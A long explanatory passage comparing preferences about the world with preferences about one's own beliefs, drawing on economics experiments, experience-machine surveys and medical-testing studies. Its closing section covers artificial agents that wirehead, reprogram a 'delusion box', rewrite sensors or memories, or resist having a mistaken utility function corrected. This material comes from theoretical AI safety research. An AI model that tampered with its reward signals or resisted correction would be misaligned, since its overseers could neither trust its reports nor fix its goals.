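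The two carts gave participants rival explanations for the same ball. Suppose X has 80% purple balls and Y has 30% in the first cart, while X has 30% and Y has 90% in the second. Both carts are equally likely beforehand, as are X and Y. A purple ball fits the second cart slightly better, since the chance of drawing one is 60% there and 55% in the first. Someone who relies only on the better-fitting cart will give X a probability of 25%. If wanting X makes the first cart seem to fit better, that person will instead say about 73%. Someone who takes both carts into account will say 48%, and a small bias will hardly change that answer.

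Qiao classified more than 60% of participants as averaging over the carts and about 17% as relying on the better-fitting cart. Higher pay for X raised the reported probability of X by 8.4 percentage points among those who relied on the better-fitting cart, by 0.5 points among those who averaged, and by 1.7 points across all participants. Wishful thinking was weak overall and depended heavily on how people handled rival explanations. The experiment doesn't test whether people weigh comfort against bad decisions, because utility in Qiao's framework depends only on which urn the computer picked.

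Some of the other experiments Qiao reviews found no bias towards good news, and some found stronger reactions to bad news. A 2022 study by Drobner found that participants updated optimistically when they did not expect to learn the truth immediately, and neutrally when they did. This fits the idea that people allow themselves less hope when they could soon be disappointed.

### Expectations about other people's expectations

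With several people, the belief that matters may be in someone else's head. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020), in *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, describe a taxi passenger who feels guilty if she tips less than the driver expects. If she has £M, tips £t and the driver expects £τ, her utility is:

(M − t) − θ × max(τ − t, 0)

Here θ measures her sensitivity to guilt. If θ is 2, every pound she holds back from the expected tip saves her £1 but makes her feel guilt as bad as losing £2, so she gives exactly what she thinks the driver expects. If the driver correctly predicts her tip and she correctly guesses that prediction, any amount she can afford is an equilibrium. Like the basketball player, she may fulfil any of several expectations, but here she and the driver have to arrive at the same one.

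The desire to return kindness for kindness can have the opposite effect, making people want to do the reverse of what others expect. Suppose Amy decides whether to let Ben choose between keeping most of some money and handing most of it to her. If she expects him to keep most of it, giving him the choice is generous, and he will want to repay her by handing it over. If she expects him to hand it over, giving him the choice looks greedy, and he will want to keep it. When this motive is strong enough, Ben cannot have a plan that he is certain to follow and that Amy correctly expects, because her expectation would make him want to do the opposite.

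John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced psychological game theory in 1989 to deal with such cases. In an ordinary game, a player's utility depends only on how the game ends. Their theory lets it also depend on the player's beliefs about what others will do, what others believe, and so on, but only on beliefs held before the game starts. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2009), in *Dynamic psychological games*, let utility depend on updated beliefs, other players' beliefs and players' own plans.

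Updating matters because an action can reveal an expectation. In one of their examples, Ann can keep $1 or trust Bob. If she trusts him, he can share, so that each gets $2, or take $4 and leave her nothing. Bob feels guilty about disappointing her, which reduces the value of taking the money to 4 − 5β, where β is his estimate of how likely she thought he was to share. If β is below 0.4, he prefers to take the money. But if Ann cares only about money, she won't give up a guaranteed $1 unless she thinks he is at least 50% likely to share. Once she trusts him, Bob can work this out, so β is at least 0.5, taking the money is worth at most 1.5, and he shares. Ann can predict this, so she trusts him.

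### Whether one utility function is enough

A utility function that covers only outcomes can't represent everyone in these examples. Kőszegi shows this most clearly by giving the basketball player two more options, half-hearted training and working with a motivating trainer. Each row of the table shows her utility after she has formed a different expectation.

| She expected to | Work with the trainer | Train alone | Skip training | Train half-heartedly |
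|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work with the trainer | 12 | 13 | 10 | 11 |
| Train alone | 14 | 16 | 15 | 17 |
| Skip training | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Train half-heartedly | 10 | 7 | 9 | 8 |

Suppose no trainer is available. If she expected to train alone, she would train half-heartedly, and if she expected to train half-heartedly, she would skip training. Skipping training is the only option she would choose if she expected to choose it. Now suppose the trainer is available but half-hearted training isn't an option. If she expected to skip training, she would work with the trainer, and if she expected to work with the trainer, she would train alone. In this case, training alone is the only option she would choose if she expected to choose it. Both results leave aside plans to choose at random. She could have trained alone or skipped training in either case, so a utility function over outcomes would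 have to rank each above the other.

The table is a single utility function over pairs of an expectation and an outcome, and it doesn't change when she forms the expectation. It accurately describes what she wants. But she doesn't always end up with the best pair, or even the best pair in which the expectation is correct. When no trainer is available, expecting to train alone and then doing so would give her 16, but she skips training and gets 4. To predict her behaviour, we need both the utility function and an account of how she forms expectations.

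Kőszegi also proves a result in the other direction. A person whose utility depends on anticipation can differ from an ordinary agent in three ways: she may have several personal equilibria that aren't equally good, be inconsistent over time, or seek or avoid information for its own sake. If none of these is true of her, some utility function over outcomes alone predicts all her choices. Her anticipation may still matter a great deal to her, but we can't detect that from her choices, just as we couldn't detect Lena's concern for her own belief from her decision to pay for her dog's treatment.

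In *Living with Risk*, Epstein (2008) keeps a single ranking by having the person initially rank menus, which are sets of options for later. Suppose a lottery ticket is worth £10 to the person the day before the draw, but £13 two days before, because she would have an extra day to enjoy the prospect. She can also have £12 in cash. Two days before the draw, she would rather commit to the ticket than keep both options open, because she knows she would take the cash the next day. In ordinary theory, a menu is as good as its best option, so removing options never improves it. Epstein gives axioms for a ranking that breaks this rule. In *Essays on conventions in games and anticipation-dependent preferences*, Wikman (2020) gives axioms for the choices of someone who sets her expectations by weighing the joy of anticipation against the risk of disappointment.

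How someone ranks menus also gives an observer more evidence about her motives. A preference for a late draw over an early one could come from enjoying the wait, or from the general taste for late news that Kreps and Porteus allow. On Epstein's account, someone who enjoys the wait and foresees that the enjoyment will fade as the draw approaches will also pay to commit herself to the ticket, whereas commitment has no value in Kreps and Porteus's model. Demand for commitment doesn't prove that she enjoys the wait, because people commit themselves for many other reasons, including ordinary temptation.

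## What people choose when truth and belief come apart

Nobody has built bideup's two buttons, so the nearest evidence comes from surveys about hypothetical machines and from real decisions about medical tests, gifts to strangers, and forests the chooser will never visit.

### The argument from the experience machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, asks you to imagine floating in a tank while electrodes give you whatever experiences you have picked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. You think it is all really happening. In this first version you pick two years of experiences at a time and come out briefly to pick the next two. In the version Nozick published in 1989, you can enter for life, and you forget having entered. Other people can use the machines too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. The argument runs:

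1. The machine would give you better experiences than your life will.
2. If you cared only about your experiences, you would therefore plug in.
3. You would not plug in.
4. So you care about something besides your experiences.

The four steps are enough to support a claim about preferences, but philosophers usually go on to draw a conclusion about well-being, which requires a further premise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* presents the move to well-being as an inference to the best explanation: reality matters to most people, and the best explanation is that it is valuable.

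Some people refuse to plug into the experience machine because they have responsibilities to others. The encyclopedia treats such answers as a failure to follow instructions, because the case is supposed to be about what is good for the person who plugs in. But they are relevant here, because someone who stays out for the sake of a dependant seems to have a preference about the world itself rather than about their own future beliefs, especially as the machine would have removed any guilt. Refusing because the machine might break down is not evidence of either kind of preference.

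A refusal also doesn't show which facts a person cares about. Nozick would refuse because we want to do things as well as seem to do them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made. He then imagines a "result machine" that produces any result in the world that you would have produced. It could keep your real dog happy while you lie in the tank walking an imaginary one. If you cared only about the dog's mood and your own beliefs about it, you would have everything you wanted. Nozick suspects that we would still refuse, because we want to live our own lives in contact with reality.

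That is closer to a relational preference than to concern for the dog. The truth-lover, who wants only true beliefs, would also refuse the experience machine. bideup's buttons separate the two motives because both leave you equally wrong.

### What surveys of the machine have found

Nozick relied on his own intuition that people would refuse the experience machine. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, surveyed first-year marketing and philosophy students to test this, and 66 of the 79 who read Nozick's version preferred reality. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven later found a similar result with a shorter version, which 71% of participants refused.

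In 2010, Felipe De Brigard reversed the experience machine case. He asked participants to imagine learning from a reliable source that they had been in a machine all along, and to choose whether to unplug. One group were told that in reality they were in a maximum-security prison, and another that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Other researchers have since asked about strangers. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, made the stranger's two possible lives equally happy. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, varied what happens to the chooser's family and friends.

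| Study | Participants | Version | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers, 2013 | 79 students | Nozick's own case | 84% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | 24 students | Already inside, prison outside | 13% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | 24 students | Already inside, Monaco outside | 50% |
| Weijers, 2013 | About 80 students | A stranger who has spent half his life in each | 45% |
| Rowland, 2017 | 81 online workers | A similar stranger, equally happy either way | 90% |
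| Weijers, 2018 | 140 online workers | A permanent place for yourself | 58% |
| Weijers, 2018 | 101 online workers | The same, with family and friends in machines of their own | 32% |

The 13% figure comes from De Brigard's prison version, in which three of the 24 students chose to leave, but the encyclopedia cites it as though it were the result for reversed machines in general. In another of De Brigard's versions, which said only that life outside was quite unlike life inside, 59% chose to stay. When Basil Smith put a similar case to a more varied group in two countries, 71% chose to stay.

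### What the reversed machines show

De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. Suppose that living in reality is worth R to you, the machine's extra pleasure is worth P, and staying where you are is worth S. If you start outside, you refuse to plug in when:

R + S > P

If you start inside, you unplug only when:

R > P + S

With R = 3, P = 5 and S = 4, you refuse both to go in and to come out. You refuse to go in even though you value reality less than the extra pleasure, but you still give reality a value of 3. The reversed cases make refusals a poor measure of how much people care about reality, but they don't show that people care only about experience.

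In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still defends this explanation and adds risk aversion as another influence. Either could make someone turn down a permanent move to an unfamiliar life, but neither explains why 21 of 24 students stayed in the machine when the alternative was prison and only 12 of 24 did when it was Monaco. Rowland suggests that many people value both reality and pleasure but give pleasure more weight. The difference could also come from people who care only about pleasure, since Monaco is more pleasant than prison.

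Weijers tried to remove the status quo bias instead of reversing it. In his scenario, a stranger called Boris has switched between the machine and reality all his life without knowing it, and has had most of his enjoyable experiences in the machine. The share of people choosing the machine was about 40 percentage points higher than in Nozick's version. Weijers attributes 16 of those points to rewriting the scenario to remove distractions, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to giving the stranger a history in both places. The stranger's history is the change aimed most directly at the status quo, and it accounts for less than a third of the rise.

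Weijers asked what would be best for Boris to do "for himself". You could answer that he should take the machine and still not want it for yourself, just as you could think a quiet job would be good for you and not want one. The answers are opinions about well-being, which was Weijers's subject, and only indirect evidence of preference.

Rowland asks the same question but stipulates that Boris will be just as happy and live just as long whichever life he chooses. Of 81 people, 73 chose reality. Seven of the other eight gave explanations suggesting that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people had no option to answer "the two lives are equally good". Rowland replies that only one of the 73 gave an explanation suggesting this view, and that indifferent people should have split about evenly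 between the two options.

The reply is convincing, but the result is modest because Boris gives up nothing to get reality. Someone who was nearly certain that only experience matters could still choose reality in case they were wrong. Rowland's survey suggests that R is above zero for almost everyone, but it doesn't show whether R would outweigh much pleasure.

### Friends, pills and disbelief

Smith pointed out that people who leave a machine also lose everyone they know inside it, so their reluctance to leave may reflect attachment to those people rather than inertia. Weijers's 2018 surveys followed this up by asking people to imagine being offered a place in a machine. The machine would serve one person, who would meet only improved imitations of friends and family, and 42% of respondents thought they should accept. When the description added that all their family and friends had already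 entered their own machines and would be permanently out of contact, 68% thought they should.

The machine's experiences were equally good in both versions, so anyone who cared only about experience should have accepted in the first, where the machine was "vastly more enjoyable" than life. The extra 26 points seem to come from people who wanted the company of the real people, not just the experience of it, and who saw much less appeal in reality once they could no longer have that company. However, different groups saw the two versions, so nobody changed their mind, and the second version also made life outside lonelier.

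Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill. Only 29% had accepted their machine, but 53% would take a pill that gave them similar pleasure while they went on living in the world. Hindriks told Mousa (2024), in *'Experience machines'*, that 89% would take a pill that improved their abilities without changing how they saw reality. The encyclopedia describes the experience pill as changing a person's feelings but not their perception of the world. If so, taking it isn't evidence of a belief-directed preference, because a person can want to feel better about a sad dog without wanting to believe that it is happy.

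Many people who refuse the machine don't accept the terms of the story. In Weijers's sample, 34% of those who preferred reality gave reasons that ignored part of the description, such as doubting that the machine would work, and another 10% imagined drawbacks that weren't there. Excluding all these answers leaves about 37 of the 66 refusals against 13 acceptances, so 74% of the remaining sample still prefers reality. Some of the excluded answers may be sound, since Weijers counted "scary or unnatural" as an embellishment, and Nozick objected that the machine's world is man-made. Philosophers do no better at following the story. Guido Löhr found failures of this kind in 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople.

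All these choices are hypothetical. Smith argued that nobody filling in a questionnaire is in the state of mind of a person facing the real decision. The encyclopedia's reply is that detachment improves judgments about what is valuable. That may be true, but it also makes the answers worse evidence of what people would do. In medicine, for example, more people say they would take a genetic test than take one when a clinic offers it.

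### Declining a test for Huntington's disease

Huntington's disease, an inherited condition, motivated Alaoui's model of people who prefer never to know. A child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene, and since 1993 a blood test has been able to show for certain whether someone carries it. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, used records of 1,001 people at risk in the United States and Canada, none of whom had taken the test when they joined the study. Investigators examined them about every nine months for roughly ten years and asked how likely they thought they were to have the gene. Fewer than 10% took the test.

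People who had not been tested were far too optimistic about their risk. Among those whom an investigator judged to have definite signs of the disease, the average estimate of their own risk was 52%, and 11% said they had no chance of carrying the gene. They also acted on this optimism. Known carriers were more than twice as likely to have retired as known non-carriers, but untested people retired at the same rate as non-carriers, even when their symptoms put their risk at 90% or more.

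Oster and colleagues explain this with Brunnermeier and Parker's theory, in which people hold the beliefs that make them happiest on average once the cost of bad decisions is counted. Testing takes away the option of believing that you are well. In a simplified version, let believing you are healthy be worth 6, let planning for a healthy life when you are ill cost 10, and let p be your true risk:

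Untested: 6 − 10p

Tested: 6(1 − p)

Taking the test is worth 4p more than not knowing. If the trouble and expense of taking it amount to 3, you will take it only when p is above 0.75. This matches the data, where people were more likely to test as their signs grew worse. Eliaz and Spiegler discussed the opposite pattern, in which patients avoid a test because they fear they are ill. If believing you are healthy were worth more than 10, you would refuse even a free test, whatever your risk.

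A high enough cost of testing could explain low uptake without any preference about beliefs. Oster and colleagues reply that it wouldn't explain why estimates are so hopeful, or why many people take the test only after symptoms have made the answer clear. The hopeful estimates are weaker evidence than they seem, because the investigators didn't share their assessments with the participants, and 52% is almost exactly the risk participants had known about since learning of their parent's illness. Some may not have recognised their symptoms, which include impaired thinking. But this can't explain why some put their risk at zero. The exact figures also need checking against Oster and colleagues' 2016 corrigendum.

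### Paying not to be tested for herpes

*Fantasy and Dread* (Ganguly and Tasoff, 2016) tested whether people would pay to avoid learning if they had herpes. The participants, 194 sexually active adults aged 18 to 25, gave blood and learned about the two types of herpes simplex virus. Type 1 usually causes cold sores, and type 2 affects the genitals. According to Jefferson Public Radio (2014), graphic information made it clear which was worse. Participants could then give up $10 to avoid having their blood tested, and they were three times as likely to avoid the test for type 2 as the test for type 1.

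Because everyone had already given blood, fear of needles can't explain the refusals. The ordinary value of information can't explain the difference between the two types either. A result for type 2 matters more to what you should do with future partners, so an ordinary agent should want it at least as much. In a separate experiment, participants could pay to learn immediately whether they had won a lottery, even though they couldn't act on the answer. *Fantasy and Dread* reports that the larger the prize was, the more likely they were to pay. People want early news of things they look forward to and avoid news of things they dread, as Golman and Loewenstein's attention theory predicts.

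The lottery result has fewer confounds than the testing result. Someone who tests positive for type 2 ought to tell future partners, and may prefer not to know so as to avoid that duty. That person wants to avoid an awkward conversation or a year alone, which are facts about the world, and would refuse the test even if the belief itself were painless. The pictures may also have frightened people into refusing a result they would otherwise have taken calmly.

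### Staying ignorant of harm to others

Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang studied the second motive directly in 2007. In their basic game, one person chose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 for each of them. Of 19 people, 74% chose the equal split. In another version, the chooser still knew which option paid them $6 and which paid $5, but a coin flip had determined whether the stranger's payments were swapped. If they were, the $6 option was better for both people. The chooser could find out for free by clicking a button.

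Of 32 choosers, 44% didn't click. Among those whose payments were in fact the original ones, 63% took the $6, compared with 26% when everyone knew the payments. Good's theorem implies that a person who cares only about the two payments never does worse by clicking, and a person willing to give up $1 for the stranger does better. So some people seem to behave generously only when they can't avoid knowing how their choice affects the stranger.

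Laziness explains part of this. Zachary Grossman found in 2014 that 45% of choosers stayed ignorant when they had to click to learn the payments, 25% when they had to click either way, and only 3% when they had to click to stay ignorant. Others may be selfish and have no use for the information. A 2023 meta-analysis by Linh Vu and colleagues pooled 6,531 participants in games of this type. About 40% avoided the information, and generous choices were 15.6 percentage points rarer than when everyone received it. If the people who chose to look behaved as they would have if everyone had been informed, generosity fell by about 39 points among the avoiders. Many avoiders would have taken the selfish option even with the information, but a substantial minority would have chosen generously.

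This minority may want to believe that it is fair, or it may want never to harm anyone knowingly, which is a preference about what one knows when acting. A pill that made people forget a selfish choice, which no version of the game has offered, would satisfy only the first wish, because they would still have knowingly taken the money.

### Whether donors care about recipients

Charity looks like a more direct test, since a donor gives up money for someone else's benefit. In James Andreoni's theory of warm glow, from around 1990, a donor's utility can depend on her own consumption, the total the recipients get and the size of her own gift. A donor who cares only about the first two is a pure altruist. If the government taxes her £10 and passes it to the charity she supports, she will give £10 less, because that leaves her consumption and the recipients' total unchanged. Economists call this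 complete crowding out. A donor who also enjoys giving will cut her gift by less.

Laboratory estimates of crowding out vary. Andreoni found about 71% in a 1993 experiment, and Gary Bolton and Elena Katok found about 74% in 1998. Mark Ottoni-Wilhelm, Lise Vesterlund and Huan Xie (2017) paired each participant with a child whose family had lost its home in a fire. An extra dollar from others displaced 97 cents of the participant's gift when others had given the child little, and 82 cents when they had given a lot. They concluded that concern for the child explained most of the giving. Heidi Crumpler and Philip Grossman (2008) removed that reason to give. They cut their own donation by a dollar for each dollar a participant gave, so the charity received the same total whatever participants did. More than half still gave something, and the average gift was about a fifth of the money they had.

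These experiments separate donors who care about the recipient from donors who care about their own part in helping, but they don't separate world-directed from belief-directed preferences. A donor who only wants to believe that the child has enough will also give £10 less when someone else gives £10, because she already believes that the child has that money. Complete crowding out therefore fits her and a pure altruist equally well, for the same reason that Maya and Lena paid the same for their dogs' treatment. A person who gives when the total is fixed wants to have given, which is a fact about what she did. If she understood the rules, she can't have given in order to believe that she made the charity richer.

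In *A Theory of Good Intentions* (2014), Paul Niehaus describes donors who enjoy the good they think they are doing. If you buy a bad kettle, you soon find out, but if you give to a bad charity on another continent, you may never find out, so you can go on thinking well of your gift.

Suppose one charity does either 10 units of good per pound or none, with equal chances, and another reliably does 7. A free report shows which is true of the first charity. A donor who cares about recipients reads it, then gives to the first charity if the report is good and to the second otherwise. Her pound does 8.5 units of good on average, compared with 7 without the report. A donor who has persuaded herself that the first charity is excellent already enjoys believing that she does 10 units of good, so the report can only lower that figure. If her beliefs were calibrated, she would read the report even if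 she cared only about how much good she later believed her gift did, because reading it would raise that figure from 7 to 8.5 on average.

So donors' indifference to evidence about charities supports Niehaus only if we can also show that donors are too hopeful. Dean Karlan and Daniel Wood (2017) mailed some past supporters of a charity a letter with a personal story, and others a letter in which scientific evidence of the programme's impact replaced part of the story. The evidence barely changed average giving, but people who had previously given large amounts gave more, and those who had given small amounts gave less. This is consistent with some donors wanting to do good and others wanting to feel that they have, but also with people enjoying stories more than statistics.

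### Outcomes that nobody will report

People make wills, plant trees that will mature in a century, and give money to protect places they will never see. If they will never learn the outcome, it is hard to see how they could be acting in order to believe later that it happened. But as the example of the plaque on Wentworth's spacecraft showed, people's choices can affect their later beliefs even if they get no report, because they remember what they chose.

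Economists who study nature conservation have called this motive existence value since John Krutilla's work in 1967. He described people who take satisfaction in knowing that wilderness remains, though they would hate to be out in it. On that description, their enjoyment comes from the knowledge. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska, Richard Carson and colleagues asked American households what they would pay to prevent another like it, and the median answer was about $31. Most would never visit that coast, but they would have remembered paying and could have gone on thinking of the coast as clean.

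In a well-known survey, William Desvousges and colleagues asked different groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, which seems to suggest that people care more about the comfort of thinking they have helped than about the birds. Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch proposed that people in such surveys are buying moral satisfaction, which doesn't depend on the number of birds. But people are also bad at picturing large numbers, and someone who can't tell 20,000 birds from 200,000 might still care very much about birds.

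After you die, you no longer have beliefs about the world. Samuel Scheffler, in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), imagines learning that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after you die peacefully in old age. He expects that many people would lose motivation for projects such as cancer research. If so, the future after our deaths matters to us. But you would know about the destruction while you were alive, so we can't tell from this case whether you mind the end of the world or the years of thinking about it.

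A defender of the belief-directed reading can always say that what you value is the present thought that your children will be provided for. Unlike the argument that agents value only their representations, this is a claim about human motives and could be false. It predicts that your bequests will depend on how long you have left to enjoy the thought. Suppose you are dividing your estate between a forest and your nephew, and you would take £100 from your nephew's share for each year you can enjoy thinking the forest is safe. You would move £1,000 to the forest with ten years to live, but only 27p with one day to live. Someone who wants the forest to survive has no reason to change the division as death approaches.

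Most people would surely find it strange to cut a bequest because they had only a day left to enjoy the thought of it. This supports the world-directed reading but doesn't settle the matter, because a person might want above all to die with an easy conscience, and that could be worth as much for a day as for ten years. To rule this out, we would have to offer a dying person the two buttons. One saves the forest but makes them spend their last day thinking it lost, and the other does the reverse.

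### Which findings separate the two

A finding can distinguish preferences about the world from preferences about one's future beliefs only if one option would make the world better, another would leave the chooser believing that things had gone better, and the choice has no simpler explanation.

| Finding | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Paying to learn a lottery result early | Separates | The news could not change the prize or any decision |
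| Paying to avoid a herpes test | Separates, less securely | Some may have wanted to avoid telling partners |
| Choosing reality when pleasure is equal | Separates reality from experience | It doesn't separate concern for facts from love of truth |
| Machines with better experiences than life | Mixture | Answers change with the pleasure and the company on offer |
| Declining the Huntington's test | Mixture | People weigh hope against better plans, but may also misjudge their symptoms |
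| Staying ignorant in sharing games | Mixture | Some would be generous if informed, and others are selfish or don't bother to click |
| Crowding out of gifts | Neither | Donors' beliefs about the recipients match the facts |
| Giving when the total is fixed | Neither | It shows a wish to have given |
| Payments for unseen wilderness | Neither | People remember paying |

The two clearest results on real choices both show that people care about what they believe. Evidence that people care about the world itself comes mainly from questionnaires, because experimenters can easily withhold unwelcome information but can't easily bring about something that participants will later disbelieve. An experimenter could partly solve this problem by using small sums and relying on ordinary forgetting. Participants might divide a few pounds between a charity and themselves as one of fifty similar decisions,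 knowing that nobody would ever remind them which of the fifty had counted. Those who gave as much as people who expected a receipt would be giving for the recipients' sake, or at least not for the memory of giving.

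## Artificial agents that value the world, a signal or an estimate

A programmer can offer an artificial agent a choice like bideup's two buttons, which nobody can offer people, and can also write the agent's utility function. Researchers have used this freedom, mostly in theoretical work, to find out which designs would choose to fool themselves.

### What the utility function takes as input

The essay *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* draws a boundary between an agent and its environment and sorts agents by what they assign utility to. An environment-based agent values states of the world, as the paperclip machine does. An observation-based agent values its sensor inputs, and an internal-based agent values its internal states, such as its memories or its happiness. An action-based agent values its actions, like a robot whose only goal is to twitch. Agents can mix these types, as people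 do when they value both the world and their own happiness.

Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of winning a game of chess, and a sensor will report 1 if the agent wins and 0 if it doesn't. Instead of playing, the agent could tamper with the sensor or with its own memory, and either would forfeit the game. It could rewrite the sensor to always report 1, and remember doing so, or it could rewrite its memory so that it becomes certain it won.

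| Option | Chance of winning | Expected sensor reading | Expected later credence that it won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Rewrite the sensor | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rewrite the memory | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An agent that values winning a game plays the game. One that values a high sensor reading rewrites the sensor, and one that values believing it won rewrites its memory. Only the last of these has a belief-directed preference. The sensor's reading is a fact about equipment, and an agent can want it to be high while knowing that it lost.

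Researchers call both kinds of tampering wireheading, which means acting on the signal or internal state that registers success instead of on what it is meant to register. The name comes from 1950s experiments in which rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward centre of their brains. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* questions whether the word describes a single kind of behaviour. An internal-based agent might put wires in its head, while an observation-based agent would build itself a virtual reality and typically leave its head alone. Each gets what its utility function favours, so neither is malfunctioning.

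Behaviour rarely shows which type an agent is. In one of the essay's examples, Alice refuses to enter a perfect virtual reality. She may care about the world, or only about her observations and intensely dislike observing herself go in. The essay favours the first description because it is simpler. Behaviour can reveal more in a very small world. If the world contains only a switch and an agent always flips it, the agent can't simply prefer one position of the switch. But an agent that hasn't discovered how to fool its sensors will act the same whether it values the world or the sensor reading, just as Maya and Lena paid the same for their dogs' treatment.

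### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) imagines a "delusion box" that sits between the world and an agent's sensors. At each step, the agent sends an action to the world and a short program to the box. The box runs the program on whatever the world sends back, and the agent observes the result. The box passes everything through unchanged until the agent reprograms it.

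Ring and Orseau considered four idealised agents with unlimited computing power. One is a reinforcement-learning agent, which tries to get as much reward as possible, where reward is a number between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of each observation. It programs the box to report a reward of 1. Let p be its credence that the box exists, and let r be the average reward it would get without using the box. Using the box is worth at least p per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most pr + (1 − p), which allows for perfect rewards if there is no box. So the agent will use the box by the time that:

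p > 1/(2 − r)

If r is 0.6, it needs to be no more than about 71% sure that the box exists.

A goal-seeking agent gets utility once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that utility. Suppose reaching the goal takes ten steps and the box can display success in two. Faking success then has an expected utility of p/4, where p is the probability that the fake works, compared with 1/1,024 for reaching the goal. The agent prefers to fake success when p is above 1/256, or about 0.4%.

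A prediction-seeking agent gets utility whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It programs the box to show the same thing forever, so its predictions are always correct. Its preference is relational, because it wants its predictions to match its observations, but it satisfies that preference by making the observations easy to predict. Wanting to be right therefore doesn't protect an agent from the box if the agent can choose what it has to be right about.

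Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids relying on the box. It gets utility from ruling out hypotheses about its environment, and it can't learn anything about the outside world from a box that shows what the agent told it to show. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version of the agent that already knows how its environment works, and they expect similar behavior from a version that has to learn this.

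The reinforcement-learning agent need not be deluded, because it changes only the reward and still receives accurate information about everything else. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents replace their view of the world with one they have made up. Ring and Orseau then also let the environment rewrite the agents' code. Once the reinforcement-learning agent has guaranteed its reward, its only remaining risk is losing the code that collects it. In a simplified case, its best plan is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to survive.

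### Utility over histories and over models

Daniel Dewey's observation-utility agents, also from 2011, assign utility to the whole history of their actions and observations. Some of them would use the delusion box, including Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker, whose utility depends only on the observations in its history. But the history also includes the agent's actions, so a utility function can give 1 to a report of a win that follows a legal checkmate, and 0 to the same report after the agent has rewritten the sensor. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, count this as the main advantage of utility functions over rewards. This approach works only if the designer can recognise tampering in a long record of movements and sensor readings.

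Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI, a theoretical reinforcement-learning agent, to a wider class of utility functions over histories. Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history, so the designer also has to decide what an unfinished history is worth.

With Bill Hibbard's model-based utility functions (2012), an agent uses its history to build a model of the environment, and its utility depends on the state of the environment in that model, not on the reward. In the chess example, the agent leaves the sensor alone for the same reason that the paperclip machine won't overwrite its estimate. The design needs an accurate model and a designer who can say which of the model's states count as wins. Everitt and Hutter (2016) point out in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* that the second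 requirement is hard to meet if the model is a neural network, because its internal states aren't labeled.

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard compares this design to his own reasons for not taking methamphetamine. He predicts from his model of the world that he would become addicted and stop caring about his health and his wife. This prediction explains his decision only if he judges the addict's life by what he cares about now. If he judged it by what he would care about as an addict, the same accurate prediction might lead him to take the drug.

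### Judging the future by present or future utility

Everitt and colleagues show how much this choice matters with the example of a chess-playing agent. The agent discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that gives 1 whatever happens on the board.

Suppose the agent will play forever and each game counts nine tenths as much as the one before. Winning every game would be worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. The agent now wins half its games, which is worth 5. If it changes its utility function, it will no longer have a reason to try and will win only one game in twenty, which is worth 0.5 by its original utility function. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of evaluating the change.

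| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | How it expects to play after the change | Value of no change | Value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | As it does now | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | As it does now | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | The one it has now | As its changed self would | 5 | 0.5 |

They prove that making the change is always optimal for a hedonistic agent, even if it correctly predicts how badly it will play. An ignorant agent is indifferent to the change, so it could ruin itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal plan, everything its later selves actually do will also be optimal by its original utility function. Hibbard had previously proved only that at least one optimal plan leaves the agent unmodified, which doesn't rule out harmful plans tied for best.

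The result assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do to it, and that modifying itself doesn't directly affect what it observes. It also doesn't rule out tampering with the sensor. In the chess example, the agent's original utility is the reward it receives, so a realistic agent would alter the chess program to report a win, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. By contrast, an agent that values winning but judges the future by the utility function it will have then would leave the sensor alone and replace its utility function.

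The same two issues arise if you are the dog lover who presses button B. A hypothetical pill would make you delighted with any dog's condition, even if you knew the dog was miserable. The pill wouldn't give you any false beliefs, so we can't infer from your refusal to press A whether you would take it. You would refuse it if you judged the future by what you want now, but you might accept it if you judged by what you would want afterwards.

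Judging by present utility also has drawbacks. If the designers made a mistake in the original utility function, a realistic agent will resist having it corrected. And if they intended the agent to learn better values over time, it may rewrite itself so that it stops learning.

### Agents that steer what they learn to value

Dewey also proposed a value learner, an agent that is uncertain about its own utility function. It starts with a probability for each possible function and updates those probabilities as it acts and observes. *Value learners & wireheading* explains that the agent evaluates each possible future using the probabilities it would have if that future happened. The agent therefore has a reason to prefer learning some values over others.

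*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates the danger with the "Cake or Death" example, named after an Eddie Izzard sketch. An agent thinks it equally likely that cakes are good and that deaths are good. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which is good. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, with an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

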